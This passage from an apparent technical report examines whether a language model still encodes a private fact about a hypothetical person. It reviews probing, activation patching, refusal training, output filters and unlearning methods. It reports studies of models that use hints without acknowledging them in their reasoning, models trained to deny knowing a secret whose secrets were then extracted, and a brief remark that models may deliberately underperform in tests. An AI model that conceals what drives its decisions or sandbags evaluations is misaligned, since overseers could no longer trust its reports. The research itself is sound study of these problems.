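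The absence of a drop is weaker evidence, partly because the model may have used the information in an earlier layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted and removed phrase boundaries from BERT's middle layers instead, its predictions did get somewhat worse. Later layers can also rebuild the removed information, since the method removes only what a linear probe can find. When the researchers left the words visible and removed part-of-speech information from any one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. Anyone who removes the bankruptcy and sees no change in the loan score should probe the later layers again before concluding that the model doesn't use the bankruptcy.

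### Copying activity from one run into another

Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from another run. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which compares a "clean" run with a "corrupted" one whose input differs slightly.

In Tessling's case, a researcher could run the model on her loan application and save the hidden states. The second run would use the same application with an invented name, Nora Kessling. In each run the researcher subtracts the logit for "approve" from the logit for "reject". Suppose the difference is 2 for Tessling and −1 for Kessling. In a third run, again on Kessling's application, the researcher overwrites the hidden state at the name, at one layer, with the one saved from Tessling's run, and lets the model finish as usual. If the difference rises to 1.4, the copied state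 has restored

$$\frac{1.4-(-1)}{2-(-1)}=0.8,$$

or 80% of the effect of the name. Repeating this for other layers and tokens shows where the information affects the decision.

Such a result would show that the hidden state at Tessling's name is enough to turn the decision against an applicant, but not that the bankruptcy is the reason, because that hidden state also carries everything else the model associates with her, including the bakery. The researcher could repeat the test with a baker whose business never failed. If that baker's hidden state lowered Kessling's chances just as much, the bankruptcy would not explain the effect. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses controls of this kind. It copies from prompts that share a rule but not the same tokens, and it patches randomly chosen components outside the suspected mechanism.

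Researchers can also change only the direction of interest in a model's hidden state. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) asked models whether one thing causes another and paired each question with its reverse. It found a direction that distinguished the two versions, then tested its role by deleting it and by swapping its value between them. The models could encode which thing caused the other without expressing it in their yes-or-no answers.

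*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of measurement and corrupted input can change the conclusions of a patching test, and that some corruptions seem to push a model into abnormal states. It recommends replacing words with similar ones, as in swapping Tessling for Kessling. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) adds that results hold only for the kind of prompt tested, so a test on loan applications is weak evidence about tenancy references. A successful patch also does not show where the fact is stored. According to *Weight Patching* (2026), activation patching finds where a signal takes effect during a run, which may be a place that only passes the signal on or combines it with others.

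Backup pathways are a particular problem for tests that disable part of a model. In 2022 Wang and colleagues studied how a small model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to". They found attention heads (components that bring in information from other tokens) that copy the right name to the output. When they disabled one, another head that normally does little took over the copying. Later work found that this backup makes up for about 70% of the loss. If a head adds 1 to the right name's logit, disabling it would lower the logit by only about 0.3, and the head would look much less important than it is.

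If the model has a complete backup pathway, removal would have no effect, even though the model was using the information. Copying can reveal such a case. When either of two pathways is enough to lower the loan score, disabling one changes nothing, but copying one into a run that lacks both lowers the score. When the model needs both pathways, disabling either one has an effect, but copying in only one does not. It therefore makes sense to use both methods.

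### Available but not acted on

A model can even write out the right conclusion and then act against it. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, demonstrated this with a game in which each of several buttons pays a random reward around its own unknown average. The player has 50 presses and must balance the best button so far against buttons that might be better. A standard method called UCB (upper confidence bound) gives each button $a$ the value

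$$\hat\mu_a+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_a}},$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is its average reward so far, $N_a$ is how often the player has pressed it, $t$ is the number of the current step and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours neglected buttons. At each step the player presses the button with the highest value.

The researchers told Gemma2 27B to write out the UCB method, calculate the values and act on them, and ran 64 games. The model identified the right button in its reasoning in 87% of cases. Even when its reasoning was correct, it pressed the right button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (the paper's introduction gives 64%). Researchers call this failure to act on a fact the model has stated the knowing-doing gap.

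The failure was narrower than the name suggests, because Gemma2 27B came close to UCB's performance when the researchers had every button tried once at the start. The model could act on information about rewards but was reluctant to try a button without any. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) suggests that such gaps can also arise because models are bad at choosing at random, even when they know the right probabilities. This may explain failures elsewhere, but UCB doesn't require random choices. The gap also appears in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In a three-button version of the test in *PaperGuide* (2026), it reasoned correctly in only 13.7% of steps and acted accordingly in 41.6% of those.

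More recent and much stronger models still have trouble turning a diagnosis into a good decision. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had four models manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. The models had to infer problems such as a congested port from a weekly dashboard and give written reasons for each order. All four named 84 to 88% of the hidden problems, usually in the week they began. The researchers scored costs on a scale where 0 is a simple ordering rule that ignores all the symptoms, and 1 is a statistical policy that uses the same dashboard (though it also has the exact probabilities behind the simulation). GPT-5.4 scored 0.62 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.49, but Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored −0.13 and −0.23, which is worse than the simple rule.

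Not all of these cases involve unused information. In one episode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly diagnosed a canal closure that lasted two weeks. It then locked in freight rates for four weeks, paid for air freight and ordered 80 more units when 117 were already on the way. The diagnosis probably affected its orders, but for the worse. GPT-5.4 mentioned spikes in freight prices in its written reasons, but in 87% of the episodes with a spike it never used its option to lock the rate. That looks more like a fact the model had but did not act on.

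Deb and Krishnan also report that during long disruptions, the models still ran out of stock in 34 to 43% of the weeks when they diagnosed the problem correctly. This is weaker evidence of a gap, because they ran out less often in weeks when they missed the problem, and severe problems are both easier to notice and harder to fix.

Reasoning before acting often helps models act on what they know. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compared models' judgements about whether a task needed an external tool with whether they then called it. In the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B, right judgement with wrong action was 43 percentage points more common than wrong judgement with right action. In the reasoning version, the difference was only 2 points. But *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), which tested decisions about cancer treatment, found that in 3 to 9% of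 items, models mentioned the correct next step in their reasoning but did not follow it in their final decision. In some of these cases, the model may have considered the step and rejected it.

Two papers offer some evidence about where the failure occurs. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that the relevant information was still decodable in the layers where the model forms its action, so it had not been lost before then. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer picked the correct answer in 74% of trials where the model had output a wrong one.

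In Tessling's case, a lender's model might mention her bankruptcy when someone asks about it and still ignore it when scoring her application. It might also use the bankruptcy in scoring without mentioning it.

### Used but not mentioned

In the opposite case, a model uses information without mentioning it. The best-known experiments on this involve reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, for example that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model switches to C, they conclude that it used the hint, since nothing else in the prompt has changed. They then check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. This is the same logic as activation patching, but researchers change the prompt instead of the model's activations.

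Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with six kinds of hint. They found that when a hint changed the answer, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). The chains of thought that left the hint out tended to be longer, so brevity does not explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit such hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

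Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged them in 70% of these. The rate for individual models ranged from 40 to 90%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75%, nearly double Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that the difference is due to more explicit hints, a looser criterion for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Judging the same cases by another method raised the overall rate from 70 to 83%, so the exact percentages mean little outside a given study. Still, every model failed to acknowledge some hints that had changed its answer. Models acknowledged the hint 79% of the time when it was an answer key obtained without permission, but only 36% of the time when it was a claim about their own earlier answer.

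A hint that appears in the chain of thought may still be missing from the final answer, which is often all that a user sees. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words connected with the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had followed it. The words appeared in both texts in 32% of cases, only in the chain of thought in 55%, and in neither in 12%. The final answer therefore contained none of these words in about two-thirds of cases. This is a crude measure, because the list included common words such as "source" and "evaluation", which can appear without any acknowledgement of the hint, and because the search would miss a paraphrase.

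A more recent study is closer to Tessling's situation because the unstated influence is information about a person. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, gave 15 models evidence of a user's preferences, such as their political leanings. The evidence came either in the user's message or in the result of a software tool, and either as a summary or as raw material such as emails. The researchers kept only cases in which the same model took no firm position without the evidence. They then calculated

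$$\text{unstated adoption}=\text{share following the preference}\times(1-\text{share of those that say so}).$$

If half of the answers follow the preference and the chain of thought states the decision to do so in 40% of these, the rate of unstated adoption is $0.5\times0.6=0.3$. In all 15 models, unstated adoption was more frequent when the evidence came through a tool, by 3 to 21 percentage points. An instruction to attribute every piece of information to its source reduced this difference in seven models but increased it in four.

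Asking the model about its reasons does not reliably solve this problem. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted reasons into models' chains of thought, such as a pretext for leaving Einstein out of an answer. The inserted reasons changed the outputs, but the models did not report their influence.

In all of these experiments, researchers could take the information out of the prompt and see what changed. They can't do that with a fact the model learned in training. Tessling's loan application never contained the newspaper notice, so there is nothing in it to delete.

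### Models trained to keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, dealt with this by training the secret into the model's weights. They trained one version of Gemma 2 9B on 500 answers to personal questions, all suited to a user of one gender. They also trained it on examples in which it denied knowing the user's gender. No training example stated the gender, so the model had to infer it. A second version learned to give clues to a secret word without saying it. The researchers also trained Llama 3.3 70B to follow encoded instructions without revealing them.

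To check that the gender model had learned the user's gender, the researchers asked it questions with two possible answers. The right answer depended on the user's gender, but the question gave no clue to it. The original Gemma model did about as well as chance. The trained model did about as well as the original did when the prompt stated the gender, so it was using the fact even though it denied knowing it.

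The researchers then tried to extract the secrets, using a smaller model as the investigator. The most effective method was to write the beginning of the secret-keeping model's reply, for example "My secret is:", and let it continue. This worked over 90% of the time for the gender and encoded-instruction models, but less well for the secret word. Tools that read hidden states also helped, but less. One reason is that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, so its hidden states may contain no trace of it at that moment. A probe might likewise miss the bankruptcy while a model declines to discuss Tessling, but find it easily while the same model scores her loan application.

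These secrets came from a single round of training on a narrow task. Cywiński and colleagues caution that secrets that arise more naturally may be more spread out inside the model and harder to find.

### Asking about consequences

The gender questions are one test that doesn't require access to hidden states. The tester asks about things that depend on the fact without naming it. For Tessling, the tester could ask whether a bank would have lent her money in 2010, whether her flour supplier was paid in full, or whether she could truthfully have declared in 2011 that she had never been insolvent.

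The model might give the right answers for any former baker, so the test needs a comparison. Suppose we ask the model the same questions about 99 invented bakers with similar names and histories. If it rates Tessling the worst credit risk of the 100, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 100. Adding more invented bakers makes the comparison stronger. Asking many more questions about Tessling would add little, because a model that happened to associate her name with failure would get most of them right. The invented names should suggest a similar age, class and nationality to hers, since these may also affect the model's answers.

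A positive result shows that something the model associates with Tessling affects its answers, but this might only be that her bakery closed. A negative result is also inconclusive, because the model may encode the bankruptcy but fail to work out what follows from it, as Gemma failed to press the right button. Letting the model reason first reduces this risk. Models may also deliberately underperform in tests, so a poor score does not always reflect what they encode.

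The table shows which results would point to each condition if the tests worked as intended. "Idle storage" means that the model encodes the bankruptcy but does not use it in the loan decision.

| Condition | Direct question | Probe, compared with suitable controls | Removing the bankruptcy from hidden states, or copying it into another applicant's | Questions about consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
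| Absence | No better than a guess | Finds nothing | No specific effect on loan scores | Same answers as for the invented bakers |
| Idle storage | No mention | Finds the bankruptcy | No specific effect on loan scores | Same answers as for the invented bakers |
| Silent use | No mention, or a denial | Finds the bankruptcy during loan scoring | Removal raises Tessling's score; copying lowers the other applicant's | Answers fit a bankruptcy |
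| Open statement | States the bankruptcy | Usually finds the bankruptcy | Removal makes the statement less likely; loan scores may or may not change | Usually fit a bankruptcy |

Results may not match any row. Suppose the model's answers about consequences fit a bankruptcy, but removing the bankruptcy from the hidden states leaves Tessling's loan score unchanged. The model may use the fact for some questions but not for loans, or it may use it for loans too, with a backup pathway or a later layer compensating for the removal. Copying the bankruptcy into another applicant's run could help decide between these explanations. If that applicant's score falls and the controls have no such effect, the model can use the fact in loan decisions.

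Absence is the hardest of the four to establish, because the only evidence for it is a failure to find the fact. The probe may have examined the wrong layer or prompt, and the questions may not have made the model retrieve the fact. A developer who wants to tell Tessling that the bankruptcy is gone should first run the same tests on a similarly obscure fact that the model is known to hold. If the tests don't detect that fact either, failing to detect the bankruptcy is very weak evidence that it is gone.

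## Refusal training, instructions and output filters

A developer who receives Tessling's request could leave the bankruptcy in the model and stop users from reading about it. The developer could train the model to decline questions about it, add an instruction not to mention it to every prompt, or check the model's output before it reaches the user. These methods differ in which disclosures they miss and in what else they block.

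### Training a model to decline

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) separates three kinds of question a model may decline to answer: ambiguous questions, questions beyond the model's knowledge, and questions whose answers would conflict with human values. Tessling's case belongs with the third kind, since the model may well have the answer, but developers often handle such cases with the method meant for the second.

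That method goes back to *R-Tuning* (2023). As *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes it, the developer finds the questions that the model answers wrongly, replaces their target answers with something like "I don't know", and trains the model on the edited set. To make a model seem to forget, a developer gives the same target answer to every question about the forget set. Yoon and colleagues class this as behavioural refusal. Unlike in *R-Tuning*, the model learns to write "I don't know" about facts that it can recall.

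Developers can also train on preferences. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each example has a prompt $x$, a preferred reply $y_+$ and a rejected reply $y_-$. Here $x$ could be a question about Tessling's bakery, $y_+$ a refusal and $y_-$ a sentence about the bankruptcy. Training lowers the loss

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

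where $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1, and training makes the refusal ten times as likely and the bankruptcy sentence a hundred times less likely, the loss falls to 0.41. Hidden states don't appear in the formula, so a model can score well on it and still encode the bankruptcy.

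For a single next token, *MetaSteer* (2026) points out that the gap between the two log-probabilities is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final hidden state. DPO therefore acts roughly like adding a fixed vector to that state:

$$h_{\text{DPO}}(x)\approx h_0(x)+\alpha\,d^\star.$$

Such a shift can make the refusal more likely than the answer even if the earlier layers retrieve the fact as before. But the shift only approximates the net effect and doesn't identify which weights changed.

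Refusal training can produce too many refusals or too few. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) traces over-refusal partly to training examples that the model represents similarly but that have opposite labels. If a model is trained to refuse questions about Tessling but answer questions about other failed bakers, it may refuse those other questions too. It may also fail to refuse a question that doesn't name her, such as which bakery in her town closed owing money in 2009, because the question is too unlike the training examples.

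### Inside an "I don't know"

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) identified part of the mechanism behind such answers in Gemma 2. The study used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions correspond to recognisable features. The researchers asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

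One direction was active almost only on known names, such as "Michael Jordan", and another almost only on unknown names, such as the misspelling "Michael Joordan". This held for all four types of name.

The researchers then added a multiple of a direction $d$ to the hidden state at the name and at the tokens that end the user's message:

$$x\leftarrow x+\alpha d.$$

Ferrando and colleagues found the known-name and unknown-name directions in the base model, before any training to refuse. When they added the unknown-name direction in the 2-billion-parameter chat model, it refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Refusals dropped sharply when they instead altered the weights so that no component could write along that direction. Adding the known-name direction made the model invent facts about a basketball player who doesn't exist. Since the directions were already in the base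 model, the later training seems to have connected refusal to an existing recognition feature.

The unknown-name direction also weakened retrieval. Some attention heads carry facts about a person from the name to the end of the prompt, and adding the direction reduced their attention to the name. If refusal training worked by making Tessling's name look unfamiliar to the model, it might also keep her bankruptcy out of her loan score. But if it only added a refusal in the last layers, the model could refuse to discuss her and still lower her score because of the bankruptcy.

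The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden state, and a change that large can produce effects that never occur in normal use. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) repeated the intervention at the lower end of the published strengths and got 316 abstentions out of 400, up from 132. This confirms that the direction can cause refusals, but the drop in refusals after the weight change is better evidence that the model normally relies on it. Of the 184 additional abstentions, 62 rejected the name or the premise, for example by stating that no such person exists. A developer who used this method to suppress answers might therefore end up with a model that denies Tessling's existence.

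Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a circuit that is active by default leads the model to decline to answer and say it has too little information. For a familiar name such as Michael Jordan, a "known entities" feature inhibits the circuit and the model answers. The circuit stays active for the invented name "Michael Batkin". When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model claimed that Batkin plays chess. The same failure occurs without intervention when the model recognises a name but has no facts about it. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

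If Tessling's name appears once in the training data, a model built like this would probably respond that it knows nothing about her, whether or not it encodes the bankruptcy. It may still encode it, since Ye and colleagues found that a single mention can be enough for a model to do better than guessing. Her request would then appear to succeed before the developer had done anything, and a prompt with more context could bring the fact out. Asking the model whether it knows her would not solve this, because Gemma 2 leaned towards "yes" even for names about which it got everything wrong.

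Recognising a name and declining to answer are separate steps, and only some models connect them. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) found that probes could tell real names from invented ones in every family of models tested, but only Gemma-4-12B refused on its own. Moving its hidden state along a single familiarity direction raised refusals about well-known names from 24% to 100%, and moving it the other way cut refusals about unknown names from 73% to zero. Familiarity is also a poor guide to accuracy. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models on 42 well-known athletes. By a strict standard, the models gave fully correct answers for 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the athletes, in order of model size.

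A model that abstains is not always withholding an answer it knows. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) studied true-or-false questions that also offered "Unknown" as an option. Offering this option activated an override in the models' late layers, which instruction training had strengthened. When the researchers replaced the word "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", models chose the nonsense option almost as often. But the override was not reliably blocking a correct answer. Where the models abstained, their written reasoning pointed to the right answer in 40.6% of cases and to its opposite in 37.4%, which is close to chance.

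*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) found that a small subset of a model's components causally influences whether the model answers or abstains. It also cites large evaluations in which frontier models still fail to abstain reliably, and neither greater size nor longer reasoning dependably fixes this. A developer who uses this mechanism to protect Tessling is therefore relying on one that often fails at its original purpose.

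### Preference training against toxic text

The best-known study of what preference training leaves behind concerns insults and swearing. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, worked with GPT-2 medium, a small older model. Each of its 24 feed-forward layers adds up 4,096 vectors:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m_i=\phi(k_i\cdot x).$$

The vector $v_i$ makes certain words more likely, and $k_i$ determines which hidden states trigger it. The function $\phi$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps negative ones close to zero. Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and picked out the 128 vectors $v_i$ closest in direction to the probe. Many of them made swear words and insults more likely.

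They then applied DPO, using pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights hardly changed, though. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, stayed above 0.99 for every parameter, including the toxic vectors. But the hidden states now triggered those vectors less strongly. Suppose $k_i\cdot x$ used to be 3 and is now −1. The layer then adds almost none of $v_i$, although $v_i$ itself is the same. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had together moved the hidden state out of the region where the toxic vectors switch on.

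High similarity between the weights before and after training doesn't alone prove that an ability survived, because light training rarely changes weights much, whatever the model learns. Lee and colleagues found more direct evidence when they enlarged the regions that trigger just seven toxic vectors and the toxicity score went back up to 0.458.

Lee later co-wrote a revision of this account, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which studied GPT-2 medium and three larger models. The researchers set the 256 most toxic neurons (a neuron is one pair of $k_i$ and $v_i$) to their post-DPO activations and left everything else unchanged. In Llama-3.1-8B this lowered toxicity from 0.496 to 0.488, while DPO itself lowered it to 0.241. Depending on the model, these neurons accounted for 2.5 to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts across all the feed-forward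 neurons. Slightly more than half of these shifts moved the hidden state away from toxicity and the others moved it towards toxicity, with a net reduction. So DPO does not work mainly by turning down a few toxic neurons, at least in these models, but the finding that the vectors themselves barely change has held up. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, likewise cite research in which probes could still detect harmful directions after such training.

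Lee's result on toxicity can't simply be carried over to a single fact about one person, such as Tessling's bankruptcy, because toxicity is a style that many words share. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) cites evidence that models represent toxicity and facts differently, and a method adapted from knowledge removal did poorly on toxicity.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions that had gone through instruction and preference training. It used activation patching to map where each model relied on simple facts, such as which country a city is in. For Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-trained version, the maps correlated at 0.98 or more on all seven data sets. Hidden states copied from the base model nearly always worked in the trained one, but copying in the other direction often failed, so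 training had kept the old representations and added new ones. The direction associated with refusal, however, did change. The researchers set the weaker half of each map to zero before comparing, which would hide small differences. More importantly, nobody had trained these models to withhold these facts. The study shows that ordinary training leaves facts in place, but training aimed at a particular fact might alter it more.

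### Controls outside the weights

All the remaining methods leave the weights exactly as they were. The simplest is an instruction. The developer adds hidden text $x_0$ to the user's question $x$, and the model computes

$$P_\theta(y\mid x,x_0)$$

with the same parameters $\theta$ as before. No separate program checks anything, so the result depends on how well the model follows $x_0$. It may mention the bankruptcy anyway in a long conversation, or refuse to discuss some other Tessling. The instruction can even create the problem it is meant to solve. "Do not mention Nora Tessling's 2009 bankruptcy" supplies the fact to a model that might never have encoded it.

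A classifier is a separate model that scores text. An input classifier reads the user's question, and if the score exceeds a threshold, the user gets a standard refusal and the language model never runs. An output classifier reads the draft answer and either passes it or replaces it. An input classifier can't detect that an innocent question about failed bakeries will lead the model to mention Tessling. An output classifier can catch the mention, but it may miss an allusion or block an article about bankruptcy law.

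When a fact rarely comes up, a filter's false alarms easily outnumber its correct ones. Suppose 100 of 10 million answers mention the bankruptcy, and an output classifier catches 99% of these while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It correctly blocks 99 answers and misses one, but it also blocks about 10,000 harmless ones. A higher threshold would let through many of the harmless answers, but also more of those that mention the bankruptcy.

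A blocklist is cruder and easier to predict. A program compares the text with a list of names and stops or deletes the answer if it finds an exact match. An entry for "Nora Tessling" catches every sentence that contains her full name, including one about her work as a bookkeeper. It misses sentences that call her "N. Tessling" or "the baker who lost her shop".

Decoding limits apply while the model is choosing tokens. The software sets the logits of forbidden tokens so low that they can't be picked, and softmax shares their probability among the rest. In the earlier example, the model continued "In 2009 Nora Tessling went" with "bankrupt" at 84%, "abroad" at 11% and "missing" at 4%. Forbidding "bankrupt" raises "abroad" to 73% and "missing" to 27%. The system now makes a false statement about Tessling, which she may object to more than the true one. The model also can't use "bankrupt" in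 sentences about Lehman Brothers, yet it can still write that Tessling became "insolvent".

Ren and colleagues describe more selective versions. Some retrieve the data to be forgotten and block answer tokens that match it in meaning. Others adjust the logits using an assistant model trained to isolate the data's influence. These methods should make fewer mistakes over wording, but they need access to the forbidden information.

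Yoon and colleagues treat all such controls as external filters, because they leave the model's weights unchanged. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter. Filters on text also don't prevent a model from using information that it never states. A lender's system could block every sentence about Tessling's bankruptcy, and the model could still lower her loan score because of it.

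### The names that ChatGPT would not output

In late November 2024, users of OpenAI's ChatGPT found that it could not produce the name "David Mayer". According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, the chatbot stopped partway through its answer, the text already on the screen vanished, and an error message appeared: "I'm unable to produce a response." 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that the name ended the chat wherever it appeared in a prompt. Its reporter got the same error with the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley.

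The database's entry on the incident lists six names: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber, David Mayer and Guido Scorza. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that Faber, Hood, Turley and Zittrain still triggered the error after OpenAI had fixed "David Mayer".

Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT had named Hood, an Australian mayor, among those found guilty in a bribery case. His lawyers said that he had reported the bribes and that nobody had charged him with a crime. A block on his full name would stop that false claim, along with every true statement about him that uses the name.

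OpenAI first said that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy. Later it said of "David Mayer" that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name". The Deccan Herald reported that a spokesman, Metin Parlak, declined to comment on individual cases. OpenAI did not describe the tool, but it seems to have been a check outside the model, because a model trained to refuse would normally write a refusal, and here text that had already been written disappeared. When someone asked ChatGPT why it had been unable to produce the name, it replied that it wasn't sure. This is consistent with an outside check, since a model has no access to a filter that runs after it.

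The episode is not evidence of what the model encoded about any of these people, because the model can copy a name from a question without having stored any facts about the person.

The block also affected everyone else called David Mayer. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* reports that one user changed their name to David Mayer in ChatGPT's settings, and the chatbot then would not acknowledge it. If one of 40 people who share a name asks for a block, and users ask about all 40 equally often, 39 of every 40 blocked answers are about someone else. A report in the AI Incident Database added that attackers could exploit such filters. Someone could, for instance, put a blocked name on a web page to stop the chatbot from summarising it.

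Blocking the name also attracted attention. Users guessed that the entry referred to David Mayer de Rothschild, or to a member of the Islamic State who had used the name as an alias, but no evidence supported either theory. Anyone could type a name to find out whether it was blocked. If Tessling were on such a list, a curious neighbour could discover that something about her was being withheld and might go looking for it.

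### The record that a blocklist needs

A filter needs Tessling's name to keep it out of answers, so the developer has to store a record of the person who asked to be forgotten. A more precise filter needs a fuller record. It needs her town, age or trade to avoid blocking answers about other Nora Tesslings, and it needs the forbidden subject, a bankruptcy, to let through sentences about her bookkeeping. One method that Ren and colleagues survey keeps the forgotten data in a searchable store, so that the system can look up each question and add an instruction not to answer. An assistant model trained on the newspaper notice could hold a second copy of the fact.

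Developers could reduce the exposure by storing a hash of each name, a scrambled code computed from it, instead of the name itself. The filter would then compare the stored hashes with the hashes of names in each answer. But anyone who obtained the list could hash the names in a telephone directory and look for matches. Hashes also match only exact spellings, so the filter would again miss "N. Tessling".

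Refusal training has a milder version of the problem. The training examples contain Tessling's name, but the developer can delete them once training ends. The next model may learn about the bankruptcy from a fresh copy of the web, however, and the developer would then need the examples, or at least her request, to repeat the training. A blocklist needs her entry for as long as it is in use. If the developer deletes the entry so as to keep nothing about her, the filter stops working and the model can mention the bankruptcy again.

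## Further training meant to make a model forget

The developer can train the model again on the text it is supposed to forget, instead of blocking statements about the bankruptcy. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization lower the probability of that text. Other methods teach the model a different continuation or scramble the hidden states that the text produces. All of these methods change the weights and take far less computation than retraining the model without the text.

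### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training makes a continuation $y$ more probable after a prompt $x$. Gradient ascent does the opposite for the forget set $F$, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the current weights $\theta$. The idea is to run training backwards. This can only be approximate, because the original training step on the Tessling notice started from different weights, and many later steps have built on it.

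Take the earlier example of three possible continuations for "In 2009 Nora Tessling went". If an update acted directly on the logits $z$, with step size $\eta$, it would change them by

$$z_{\text{true}}\leftarrow z_{\text{true}}-\eta(1-p_{\text{true}}),\qquad z_i\leftarrow z_i+\eta\,p_i,$$

where $p$ is the current probability and $i$ is any other answer. With $\eta=5$, the first two updates give:

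| Answer | Logit at start | Probability | Logit after one update | Probability | Logit after two | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bankrupt | 6.00 | 84% | 5.22 | 60% | 3.24 | 5% |
| abroad | 4.00 | 11% | 4.57 | 32% | 6.15 | 88% |
| missing | 3.00 | 4% | 3.21 | 8% | 3.61 | 7% |

Probabilities must add up to 1, so when training lowers the probability of "bankrupt", other answers become more likely. The loss function doesn't specify which ones, and in this case the most likely false answer gains most. Eldan and Russinovich (2023) describe the same problem in *Who's Harry Potter?* with the sentence "Harry Potter's two best friends are". If training penalises "Ron", the model's first choice becomes "Hermione".

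Like the DPO loss, this loss has no term for the hidden states, and changing the last layer alone could produce the numbers in the table. Real updates usually change weights throughout the model, but the loss is the same whether the middle layers no longer encode the bankruptcy or still encode it while a later layer cancels its effect on the output.

Most words in a forget set are unrelated to the information to be forgotten. In Eldan and Russinovich's example, Harry introduces himself with "Hello. My name is", and penalising "Harry" there mainly makes the model worse at predicting how people give their names. Ren and colleagues describe later versions that score individual words or passages and apply gradient ascent only to the most relevant ones. In the Tessling notice, they might apply it to "bankrupt" but not to "in 2009".

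The worst failure is collapse, in which the model produces repetition and gibberish. In the example, the third update and every one after it would lower the logit for "bankrupt" by almost 5, even though the word's probability would already be below one in 100,000. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, identify this constant push as a main reason why models trained this way collapse. In one of their tests, ascent came closest to the retrained reference at the sixth update and then got much worse. They found no pattern that a developer could use to decide when to stop. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, quote a model trained with a variant of ascent, whose answer about an invented author's career ended in "running running running".

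### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimization (NPO) to slow this process down. They took the DPO loss used in refusal training, treated the text to be forgotten as the rejected reply, and dropped the preferred reply:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

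Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the model before unlearning. For each example, NPO pushes the weights in the same direction as gradient ascent but multiplies the push by

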